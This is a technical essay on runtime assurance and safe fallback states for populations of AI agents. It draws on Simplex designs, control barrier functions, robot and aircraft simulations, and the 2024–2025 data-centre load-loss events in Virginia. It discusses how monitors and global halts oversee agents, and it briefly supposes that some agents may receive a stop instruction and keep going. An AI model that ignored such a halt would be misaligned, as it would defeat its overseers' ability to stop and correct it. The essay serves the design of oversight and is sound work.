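# The missing safe fallback state when runtime assurance is applied to populations of AI agents

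## Safe fallbacks, recoverable states and what changes with many agents

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it runs and overriding it before it can reach an unsafe state. It lets people use a machine that nobody knows how to verify in full, because something simpler can take over. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, opens with this incident and stresses that the method works the same way whether the pilot is a person, a neural network or any other controller too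 complicated to prove correct.

Engineers would like the same protection for AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. For one aircraft near the ground, "wings level and pull up" is a good fallback when the pilot fails. The right fallback is much less clear for thousands of agents that buy, schedule and operate things for people and constantly affect one another. The obvious candidate is to stop them all. Judging whether that is safe requires ideas from control engineering that predate these agents.

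### The Simplex design

The standard form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system; it is capable and often learned from data, but unverified. A fallback controller (also called the baseline or backup controller) is usually much worse at the task, but simple enough for engineers to prove properties of its behaviour. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the fallback when the advanced controller might otherwise take the system into a state from which the fallback could not recover it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, even if that means abandoning the task.

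Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s for factories that were too expensive to shut down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to raise a plant's yield but never got it installed. The last attempt to modify the control code had taken the whole process down, and the line manager did not want another. The usual protection against computer failure, running copies of a program on several machines and taking a majority vote, did not help because identical copies share the same bugs. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the machines, the vote overrides the upgrade, and if they upgrade the majority, the vote lets through any bug in the new version.

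Their solution was to let different programs control the same plant, provided that each met the same safety requirements. They demonstrated this by balancing an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and inviting audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. The new code could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

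In the 1995 report, the Simplex safety controller was optional. Sha and colleagues intended it for equipment that is not "fail-safe", meaning equipment that can do damage when it fails. Equipment that fails harmlessly can simply be switched off, so it doesn't need a more complex fallback. This distinction matters a good deal for AI agents.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the principle with a sorting program. Suppose there is a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one with a proof. Run the fast one under a timer, allow it to rearrange the list but not to alter any item, and check the result, which is easy. If the answer is late or wrong, use the slow one. The combination is always correct, even if the "fast program" is a person sorting by hand. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated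 flight controller is meant to stay within the range of conditions that a second controller can handle, one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha attaches three conditions to any such arrangement: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work despite every fault that the designers have assumed possible. (It need not always have a proof in advance. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, show that checks at run time can replace the prior verification of the fallback.)

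### Recoverable states

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms needed to say when the decision module should switch to the fallback. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set, R, is a subset of the admissible states. If the fallback takes over in any state in R, every later state is also in R, so the system stays safe from then on.

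An admissible state can lie outside R. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car violates no constraint because it has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking at 5 m/s², it travels 400/10 = 40 m. So if the fallback is "brake at 5 m/s²", the car is recoverable when it has more than 40 m of clear road and unrecoverable when it has less. With better brakes, at 8 m/s², it would need only 25 m. The recoverable set is therefore undefined until the fallback is specified.

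The switch has to come before the edge of R, because the decision module checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the advanced controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². With 41 m of road left, the car is still recoverable. A tenth of a second later, it has travelled 2 m and sped up to 20.3 m/s, so it needs about 41.2 m to stop but has only 39 m. The module should have switched with a little over 43 m to go. Mehmood and colleagues say the general rule is to shrink R by the largest change that can happen in one control period, and to switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, ran into the same issue at NASA while proving the safety of a drone that follows another drone. They could complete the proof only after they put an upper limit on the time between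 checks.

The fallback also needs to end somewhere safe. A car can stop, and the rules for automated vehicles call a suitable stopped state a minimal risk condition (laws on AI use the term "safe state"). A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback may end in a circle that it can fly safely, and a spacecraft's may end in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues treat all of these as backup sets, meaning states from which the system can remain safe.

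### Two cars that brake at once

Now a second car joins the first on the road, and both drive at 20 m/s. The follower brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 m to stop, as before. The leader's rear bumper is 10 m ahead of the follower's front bumper. The leader brakes at 8 m/s², so it stops in 25 m. A fallen tree blocks the road 50 m in front of the follower.

Each car is recoverable on its own because it can stop short of the tree. Suppose both monitors react to the tree at the same instant and both cars brake as hard as they can. The leader's rear bumper stops 35 m from where the follower started braking, but the follower needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the leader at about 7 m/s. Both fallbacks worked as designed, but neither design accounted for the other car.

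This crash is avoidable if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8. The leader then stops in about 33 m, short of the tree, and the follower stops about 3 m behind it. That pair of actions is a joint fallback, meaning a set of fallback actions, one for each agent, chosen so that together they keep the whole system safe. The joint recoverable set contains the states of the whole population from which some joint fallback works.

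A population can be outside its joint recoverable set even when every agent is in its own. With the tree moved to 44 m from the follower and a leader 4.5 m long, each car could still stop in time if it were alone on the road. But the leader's front will hit the tree if its rear bumper goes past 39.5 m, and the follower needs 40 m to stop. If neither car can steer around the obstacle ahead, a collision is unavoidable. The joint recoverable set is therefore smaller than the product of the individual ones, which is the set of all pairings of a recoverable follower with a recoverable leader.

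One solution is to treat the agents as a single machine. Llanes, Abate and Coogan did this in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, using two small drones flying in a vertical plane. They described both drones with one eight-dimensional state, gave the pair one backup law, and computed a hundred times a second whether that law could still bring both to safety. The system corrects the drones' ordinary commands to keep that possible, even if the drones never need to follow the backup law.

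A joint fallback is practical for two agents. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a central decision module for n Simplex units has 2ⁿ combinations to choose from, since each unit may be under its advanced controller or its fallback. That is 1,024 combinations for ten units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A joint fallback for a large population therefore requires some structure that makes most of those combinations irrelevant.

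### Agent populations and the global halt

An agent population is a set of many AI agents that affect one another, whether or not they have the same owner. A global halt stops every agent in the population at once. It is one candidate for a joint fallback, with "stop" as each agent's action. Choosing it avoids a search through 2ⁿ combinations, but someone still has to show that it works, and from which states.

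Designs for AI agents already rely heavily on stopping. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that looks after the electric power systems of a vehicle fleet. When data are missing or evidence conflicts, a supervisor program triggers a "safe-halt path", in which the agent operates nothing and refers the matter to a human. When a safety property is violated, the monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) pauses the agent, rolls back its work or escalates. These responses are sensible for a single agent whose work can wait, but they are a fallback in the Simplex sense only if they have a recoverable set. For software agents, that set is hard even to write down, because the state of an agent population includes half-finished payments, promises to other agents and people who are waiting for something, whereas the state of a car is a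 position and a speed.

If a task is technical enough, it may have a proper fallback. *GURU* (2026), a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, applies Simplex through a hierarchy and puts validated algorithms beneath the learned agents, such as an established method for detecting and avoiding other traffic. There is no comparable verified algorithm for negotiating a contract. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such safety concepts to agents driven by language models an open question, because these agents fail through reasoning errors and ignored protocols, whereas older systems failed through broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The main selling point of putting a language model behind a safety gate is the prospect of replacing the model later without redoing the safety argument, but *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under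 Partial Observation* (2026) finds that a widely used way of certifying such gates does not deliver this.

Populations also make simultaneous fallbacks more likely. In the example, a single tree triggered both cars' fallbacks. A common trigger is an event like this that sends many agents into their fallbacks at once, and it can also come from inside the agents. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared causes of failure in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. Many AI agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model, or an over-sensitive monitor attached to it, could trigger many fallbacks together.

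### Four ways in which a safe fallback can be missing

A population may have no joint fallback. The two cars have none when the tree is 44 m away, and better software will not help them at that point. They can only avoid such states beforehand, by driving more slowly or further apart. For AI agents, the worrying case is a service that people cannot do without even briefly. If the agents running it are malfunctioning, letting them continue does harm, and so does stopping them if nobody can take over their work.

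In other cases a joint fallback exists, but combining the separately designed fallbacks does not produce it. The tree at 50 m is the simple case. Phan and colleagues found the same problem inside a single robot, a ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the rover's mission planner falls back to returning to the last power station. That is safe only if the navigation program gets there within an energy budget, which the navigation program's fallback guarantees but its advanced controller does not. So when the planner switches to its fallback, the navigation program must switch too. Phan and colleagues argue that giving each part its own Simplex unit is inadequate, and that all the fallbacks running together must satisfy the safety requirement of the whole system. This requirement is easy to overlook, as the NASA drone proof shows. Slagel and colleagues have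 the follower slow to a minimum speed when it gets too close to the leader, and they assume that the leader never flies more slowly than that. If the leader had its own fallback that made it hover, the proof for the follower would no longer apply.

Even when the right joint fallback exists and all the agents agree on it, they may be unable to reach it in time, or some may be unable to reach it at all. In the earlier example where the leader brakes gently at 6 m/s², the plan leaves about 3 m between the stopped cars. The follower covers that distance in roughly a sixth of a second, so the cars collide if it starts braking any later than that after the leader. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize existing methods for designing backup controllers for setting no real-time deadline for the correction, even for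 single systems. With many agents, participation is a further problem. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a whole group of robots is safe, provided that every robot runs their design. In a population with many owners, some agents may never receive the instruction to stop, and others may receive it but keep going.

Last, a safe stop can still create danger afterwards. Two cars that have stopped without colliding are still blocking the road, and an ambulance may be behind them. The Auto GCAS requirements address this kind of risk by ranking "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and the system will not activate during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up would itself be dangerous. Slagel and colleagues cite a stricter definition of a recoverable state, under which the fallback must keep the system safe and also eventually hand control back. A population that can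 stop but cannot safely restart does not meet that definition. Sha and colleagues had a procedure in 1995 for switching control programs in a factory. New programs first ran with their outputs disconnected, and the switch waited until all of them had settled. If any program failed to switch over, the system went back to the old set. This required one operator to be in charge of all the programs and the old set to still be available.

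## Robots and aircraft whose joint fallback has been proved safe

The clearest example of a joint fallback that has been proved safe is the Distributed Simplex Architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues released as a preprint in 2020 and revised for a journal in 2022. Each robot in a group has its own Simplex unit, whose decision module uses only information about that robot and its neighbours. No central computer has to choose among the 2ⁿ combinations of controllers for n robots, and the robots do not share their plans. The whole group stays safe if every robot runs the architecture and a few other conditions hold.

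### Control barrier functions

The proof relies on a control barrier function. This is a formula that gives each state a number, h, which is zero or positive when the state is recoverable and negative when it is not. Take the car from the previous section, which brakes at 5 m/s². With d metres of clear road and a speed of v, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/10,

which is the road that would be left over after a full stop. At 20 m/s with 60 m of road, h is 20.

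The car stays recoverable if its controller never lets h fall too fast. The usual rule is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. For the car, with α(h) = h, the rule works out to a cap on acceleration of 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s the car may still accelerate at 5 m/s² when it has 80 m of road. At 60 m it must not speed up, at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake as hard as it can.

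The general version covers any system whose motion fits the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes what the command adds. The rule then becomes

L_f h + L_g h · u + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here L_f h is the rate at which h changes without a command, and L_g h is the change in that rate per unit of command. At any given moment, u is the only unknown in this inequality, and it appears only linearly. A small computer can therefore find the permitted commands many times a second, provided the engineers know f and g.

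### Splitting a constraint between two robots

For a population, Mehmood and colleagues use one barrier function per robot and one per pair of neighbours. S_i is the set of states in which robot i can keep within its own limits. S_ij is the set of states in which robots i and j can keep clear of each other. The recoverable set for the pair is

R_ij = (S_i × S_j) ∩ S_ij.

In the two-car example, S_i × S_j contains the states in which each car could stop short of the tree if it were alone. Intersecting this set with S_ij removes the states in which the cars would hit each other. The whole group counts as recoverable when every pair of neighbours is in its R_ij. This pairwise structure makes large groups manageable, because thirty robots have at most 435 pairs, compared with about a billion combinations of advanced and fallback controllers.

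For robots that must stay a distance d_min apart, the pair's barrier function is

h_ij = √(4a(D − d_min)) − Δv,

where D is the distance between them, Δv is their closing speed and a is the greatest acceleration that each can manage. It is positive when the robots have room to brake. The formula has 4a where the car's had 2a because both robots are braking, so the closing speed falls twice as fast.

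That detail assumes a good deal of cooperation. In the flocking experiments, a is 5, d_min is 2 and the top speed is 2.5. Two robots that head straight for each other at top speed close at a speed of 5 and need 25/20 = 1.25 units of distance to stop closing, so they are recoverable if they are at least 3.25 apart. If only one of them reacts, it needs 2.5 units, and the two must start at least 4.5 apart. But the robots can sense one another only within 4 units, so a robot may detect a neighbour that will not cooperate too late to stay d_min away from it.

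The rule for h_ij limits both robots' commands together, in the form P_ij u_i + Q_ij u_j ≤ b_ij. A central controller could pick the two commands jointly. Without one, the robots would need an exchange of messages to agree on them. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by giving each robot half of the allowance:

P_ij u_i ≤ b_ij/2 and Q_ij u_j ≤ b_ij/2.

If both robots stay within their halves, the joint constraint holds, and neither has to know what the other will do.

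However, the split forbids some safe actions. Suppose the constraint u_i + u_j ≤ 2 is split equally, so that each robot is allowed a command of at most 1. If robot i needs a command of at least 1.5, perhaps to stay clear of a third robot behind it, it has no permitted command, even though 1.5 for robot i and 0.5 for robot j would be safe. Engineers call this infeasibility, and crowding makes it more likely because each extra neighbour adds another limit.

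### The safety theorem and its missing condition

The fallback controller picks, from the permitted commands, the one that raises the barrier functions fastest, giving the most weight to the functions closest to zero. It ignores the mission, and when Mehmood and colleagues ran a flock on the fallback alone, the robots drifted apart.

The decision module runs at fixed intervals, every tenth of a second in the flocking experiments. It estimates whether any barrier function could become negative before the next check if the robot follows the advanced controller's proposed command and all its neighbours follow the worst possible ones. If so, it switches to the fallback. It switches back only if the state passes a similar test over several intervals, with the worst commands assumed for every robot, including this one. The longer horizon keeps the robot from switching rapidly between the two controllers.

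The proof is by induction over time steps, starting from a group that is recoverable now. If at least one robot in a pair is under its advanced controller, that robot has just passed a test that allowed for the worst the other could do, so the pair will still be recoverable at the next step. If both are under their fallbacks, each keeps to its half of the constraint, so the pair is safe and remains recoverable. The same argument then applies to each later step.

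So one robot can switch to its fallback while its neighbours carry on working, which is a large advantage over a global halt. But the robots must still update at the same moments. The 2020 preprint described this assumption as a convenience that could be relaxed, but the 2022 version calls it necessary, because the two halves of a constraint only add up to the whole constraint if both robots respect them at the same time.

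The journal version also corrects a more serious omission. According to the preprint's theorem, the group stays safe if every robot runs the design and the starting state is recoverable. In the 2022 version, Mehmood and colleagues add that the fallback's optimization problem must have a solution whenever the fallback is in control. The proof always needed this condition, because a robot with no permitted command cannot satisfy its half of every pairwise constraint. Checking pairs can therefore overstate the joint recoverable set, since every pair may look recoverable while a robot in the middle of the group has no safe command left.

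### What the simulations found

The first test was a flock of 15 simulated robots. The advanced controller was the Reynolds model, which holds a flock together with three rules: move away from close neighbours, move toward the centre of the group, and match the others' velocity. In 100 runs of 50 seconds each, this model alone produced violations of the minimum distance as late as the 42nd second. With Distributed Simplex there were none. The robots spent 3.44% of their time under the fallback, which always had a permitted command available. (The preprint had reported a single run, with 2.47%.)

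With 30 robots and the same settings, infeasible states caused at least one collision in 27 of the 100 runs, though they made up only 0.0196% of the states under fallback control. A fallback that is feasible in almost every state can therefore still be unsafe if the population uses it often.

Mehmood and colleagues fixed this by making the decision module more cautious. At each step it now also calculates how far all the limits on a robot could tighten before no command satisfied them, and it switches to the fallback if that margin is below a threshold. With a moderate threshold, one run in 100 had a collision. With a threshold twice as high, none did, and the time under fallback rose from 4.79% to 9.38%. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but the result is experimental, not proved. The paper leaves a fallback that is certain to stay feasible for future work. It also notes that infeasibility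 can arise because the fallback is not powerful enough, which earlier switching may not fix.

The other two studies are smaller. In one, eight robots travelled through four rows of way-points on paths that would have made them collide, and they stayed a safe distance apart for the full 60 seconds. In the other, a two-second simulation of a small power network cut off from the main grid, Distributed Simplex kept the voltages within limits, while the ordinary controller let them exceed the limits. Each limit applied to the voltage at a single point, so there was no shared constraint to split. This study is evidence that local Simplex units work on power equipment, but it did not test coordination. None of the three studies used physical robots.

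### How much the equal split costs

The equal split is standard in robotics. Sah and Keshavan (2026) measured its drawbacks in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* by simulating groups of 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a square 5.2 m wide. Their safety filters rely on the same barrier functions, but adjust a vehicle's command as little as possible instead of switching to a separate controller. For fleets of identical vehicles, the table gives the share of control steps with no permitted command.

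| Vehicles | Equal split | Split by capability | Optimized split | Central controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.3% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 44.9% | 39.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 59.0% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 7.2% | 8.0% |

Most of the infeasibility came from the split and not from the traffic, because a central controller with the same tasks ran into it far less often. The consequences were severe. In fleets whose vehicles differed in strength, the equal split led to safety violations in 118 of 160 runs, and the optimized split in 24. (These rates are not estimates for Distributed Simplex. The vehicles here could accelerate only in the direction they faced, so they had far fewer ways out than the robots in the flock.)

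The optimized split uses a linear program to find the shares that leave the worst-placed vehicle as much room as possible. It broadcasts only the shares, and each vehicle chooses its own command. This recovers nearly all of the central controller's performance, but it again requires a central computer that knows every vehicle's state.

Even the best split can fail. Under the same constraint, u_i + u_j ≤ 2, if robot i can do no less than 2.5 and robot j can go down to −0.5, the two can stay safe together by using exactly those values. But no division of 2 into two non-negative shares allows this, because robot i would need more than the whole allowance. Sah and Keshavan make the general point that a safe joint action may exist even when no admissible division of responsibility permits it. This is a precise version of a failure described earlier, in which a joint fallback exists but separately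 designed fallbacks do not combine to produce it.

One compromise is to give more responsibility to the more capable robot. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for five kinds of robot, some of which can move in any direction while others steer like cars or can only go forward. Kim and colleagues report fewer safety violations and less infeasibility in simulations with up to 30 robots, and they also tested the method on five physical robots. Sah and Keshavan tested the same weighting and found violations in 121 of 160 runs, hardly better than with the equal split. The difference in fleets may explain the disagreement, since Sah and Keshavan's vehicles differed only in how hard they could accelerate, whereas Kim and colleagues' robots differed in how they could move.

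To find where the conflicts came from, Sah and Keshavan also collected 52 cases in which even joint control had no solution, each with 8 to 78 constrained pairs of vehicles. In 94% of these cases, relaxing the one interaction their method identified made the problem solvable again. Relaxing the constraint between the two closest vehicles, which an operator would probably try first, helped in only about 5%. So a deadlocked group may need changes to only one or two interactions, but finding them requires information about the whole group.

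### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

A different design avoids infeasibility by never discarding a safe plan until it has a new one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use a fallback controller that nobody has verified and that may be wrong. Safety comes from checking its plans as the system runs:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
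2. The fallback controller extends it into a plan, meaning a sequence of commands for all the agents that begins with the proposed one.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

A plan is permanently safe if every state it passes through is admissible, including those reached by repeating its last command forever. For a car, "pull over and stop" can be such a plan. The safety theorem shows that if the first stored plan is permanently safe and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans, the system always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers produce. A second theorem shows that the advanced controller stays in charge throughout if its commands always leave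 a safe plan available and the other two components always find and accept one.

One test of Black-Box Simplex simulated 15 F-16s, evenly spaced around a circle 90,000 ft across and all flying toward its centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu mainly handles encounters between two aircraft, so the test was well outside its usual conditions. The aircraft could not stop, so the first stored joint fallback had them all fly in clockwise circles forever. With the neural networks alone, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and no two came closer than 1,500.5 ft, against a required separation of 1,500 ft.

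Results were similar for smaller groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 ft of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 ft apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 ft apart and stay closer to their intended routes.

The guarantee depends on the simulation, though, so the decision module needs an accurate model of every aircraft and enough time to run it. On a laptop, Mehmood and colleagues could simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. A real fleet would need faster code or many processors. If the checks often ran out of time, the aircraft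 would stay safe but spend much of their time following the stored plan.

### Groups that are safe but stuck

In the original Black-Box design, all the agents fall back if any of them is at risk. Sheikhi and colleagues found that this works badly in crowds. They had robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side, with a fallback that sends every robot outward. With 11 robots, about 42% reached their destinations. With 12, 8% did, and with 13 or more, none did. The robots never collided, but they got stuck in a livelock, repeatedly approaching the centre, falling back outward and resuming.

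The remedy, called command blending, is to have fewer robots fall back. The decision module starts with the new plan for every robot. If that fails the safety check, the module switches one robot to its part of the stored plan and checks again, adding another robot each time until the combined plan is safe. In the worst case every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe, so the guarantee is unchanged. With 13 robots, about 94% now arrived, and with 16 robots, 59% did.

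This is probably the strongest evidence from robotics for graduated containment over a global halt. Both versions had the same safety theorem, but only the graduated one got any work done in a crowd. However, Sheikhi and colleagues warn that blending may be unsuitable when either all agents should complete a task or none should. This limitation matters for software because many business transactions are like this. If a buyer's agent has paid and the seller's agent then falls back, somebody is left worse off than if both agents had stopped or both had completed the sale.

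Robots can also get stuck when they all stop. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, no controller is commanding motion, and no robot has cleared the area where their paths cross. They point out that a simple rule to brake whenever the safety constraints become infeasible may cause a deadlock. According to Kim and colleagues, treating every neighbour as an obstacle that might behave in the worst possible way can also cause one.

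Rostomyan and colleagues prevent deadlock by deciding in advance which robot should give way to which. A table of numbers called the yielding matrix sets a preference for each pair of robots, and the controller takes it into account before the robots are close enough for the safety rule to force any of them to brake. The robot that is meant to yield may still go first if the situation calls for it. They derive conditions on the matrix and on the robots' ordinary controllers that rule out deadlock for any number of robots. The guarantee requires identical robots that stay in straight corridors, and a central controller that collects all their states and chooses all their commands.

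### Contracts between different components

Unlike the flock, whose robots all do the same job, the previous section's rover that must not run out of power has parts that do different jobs. For such systems, Component-Based Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, gives each part a contract that lists what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. For instance, navigation guarantees the energy budget that the mission planner assumes. Engineers can prove each contract separately, without analysing every combination of controllers.

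The contract also sets when the planner must fall back. The rover must turn around while its battery still holds enough energy for one more planning period of travel, a half turn, the return over that last stretch, and the route back to the power station. In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. This threshold is very efficient, but it leaves almost no margin for errors, and the simulation assumed there were none.

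Phan and colleagues also show how Simplex can guarantee that a deadline is met, using a rover that must visit all its targets within a set time. A service that must not lapse could be described in the same way. But a single designer wrote all the rover's contracts and wired a signal from one decision module to the other so that they switch together.

### Would the proofs hold for AI agents?

These results show that a population can have a verified joint fallback, sometimes without any central control. Whether language-model agents with different owners could have one depends on how many of the proofs' assumptions also hold for them.

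The first is known dynamics. These designs require knowing what a command does to the shared environment and how much can change between two checks. None of them needs a model of the advanced controller, so the unpredictability of language models isn't the obstacle here. Some software commands have more predictable effects than any robot's, since the balance of an account after a payment can be calculated exactly. Bounding the change between checks is harder. A robot cannot exceed its maximum acceleration, but an agent with access to an account may be able to empty it in one step. Owners could impose a limit. If ten agents share an account that must never fall below $2,000, and each can spend at most $100 between checks, the monitor has to step in at $3,000. That would give a recoverable set for the account, but it would not cover what happens to a customer whose order the agents then fail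 to place, or how another company's agents respond.

Distributed Simplex also assumes identical agents, meaning that their commands have the same effects and they share the same fallback. Two copies of one language model are therefore different agents if their permissions differ, and two unrelated models could count as identical if they work through the same restricted tool. The newer work shows that differences between agents can be handled, but equal shares then become a poor choice. Suppose two companies' agents share a spending limit of $200 a day, and one has already promised $150 to a supplier. If each gets $100, that agent has to break either its limit or its promise, even if the other needs only $50. An optimized split would solve the problem if somebody could see both companies' commitments.

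Every proof starts from a safe state. The robots start at rest or far enough apart, and the aircraft start with a plan to circle. A population of AI agents has no comparable starting point, because new agents join while others are in the middle of tasks, with unpaid bills and unfulfilled promises. The flocking design handles new robots by using a sensing range long enough that a robot outside it poses no threat before the next check. The equivalent for AI agents would be to check each one before it can take on commitments. This would protect the population only if it were already recoverable.

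Someone also has to write down the constraints, which is easy for "stay two units apart". It is nearly as easy for some duties to people, such as keeping payments within a balance or answering every patient within a day, and the rover's deadline suggests how to handle the second of these. "Do not mislead the customer" has no obvious barrier function. Other constraints, such as a limit on the total electricity that a thousand agents may use, are easy to state but do not break down into constraints on pairs of agents. Sah and Keshavan's mathematics allows constraints on any number of agents, but splitting the limit equally among a thousand would give each agent a thousandth of it, whether or not that was enough.

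The hardest assumption to meet is that every agent takes part. The flock's safety margin depends on both robots braking, and a robot cannot make up for a neighbour that refuses. A single owner can install the fallback on every robot, but when the agents have many owners, each owner has a reason not to install it. The robots spent between 3% and 9% of their time under the fallback, and a company whose agents never gave way would save that time while its competitors' agents moved aside. Regulation or a contract might force everyone to adopt a fallback, but each decision module would still need to know the state of its neighbours. A robot can measure another robot's position and speed, but a company's agent cannot observe what a competitor's agent owes or has promised, and the competitor may have good reasons to keep that private.

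## Data centres that switch to backup power at the same moment

The data centres of northern Virginia have many owners, and nobody coordinates their protective equipment. Each site has an effective fallback for when the power supply falters. Batteries or a flywheel take over at once, and generators start if necessary, so the computers keep running. Three times since 2024, a fault on a single power line has triggered this fallback at many sites together, leaving the grid with far more electricity than anyone was using. The grid absorbed the surplus each time. Engineers measured these events closely, so they are the clearest case so far of fallbacks that are safe individually but hazardous when many sites use them at once.

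### How one broken line leads to a mass switch

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage for everyone nearby until automatic switches disconnect the line, which takes a few hundredths of a second. Many short circuits, such as those caused by lightning, are brief, so the switches soon reconnect the line. If the short circuit is still there, each reconnection lowers the voltage again.

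This happened on the evening of 10 July 2024, when a surge-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt (230 kV) line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. There was one attempt to reconnect both ends of the line together, then two attempts at each end separately. Together with the original fault, these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, but no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

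Data centres get through dips like these with an uninterruptible power supply. Sites that use batteries normally return to grid power automatically as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and someone usually has to switch these sites back by hand. The owners also told NERC that some sites count the dips. Typically, three within one minute switch the whole site to backup power, and it stays there until someone reconnects it.

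In July 2024, the third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. An owner who stayed on an unstable supply could lose a rack of servers, whereas switching to batteries costs almost nothing. But companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their sites reacted alike, and nobody had checked the counting rule against the utility's practice of reconnecting lines several times. A joint fallback probably existed, at least for the battery sites, which could have run on batteries through each dip and then returned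 to the grid. However, the separately designed fallbacks did not combine to produce it.

### Why a sudden loss of demand is dangerous

A grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly what people use from one second to the next. When 1,500 MW of demand disappears, the turbines still receive as much steam or water as before. The surplus energy makes them spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency. In 2024 the frequency rose from its normal level of about 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took around four minutes to settle.

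Voltage also rises when the data centres disconnect. Heavily loaded lines lose some voltage along their length, so utilities use capacitor banks to raise it. Once the load is gone, the lines lose less voltage, but the capacitors are still raising it. In 2024 the voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring it down.

NERC judged that neither rise was large enough to threaten reliability, but a larger one could. Voltage or frequency far from normal can damage equipment and trigger the protective systems of customers and power stations that were not involved in the original fault.

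### The events of 2025 and 2026

A similar event followed on 17 February 2025, again after a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Little about it is public. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, the same as in 2024. (PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Kentucky, and Dominion is the utility in the affected area.)

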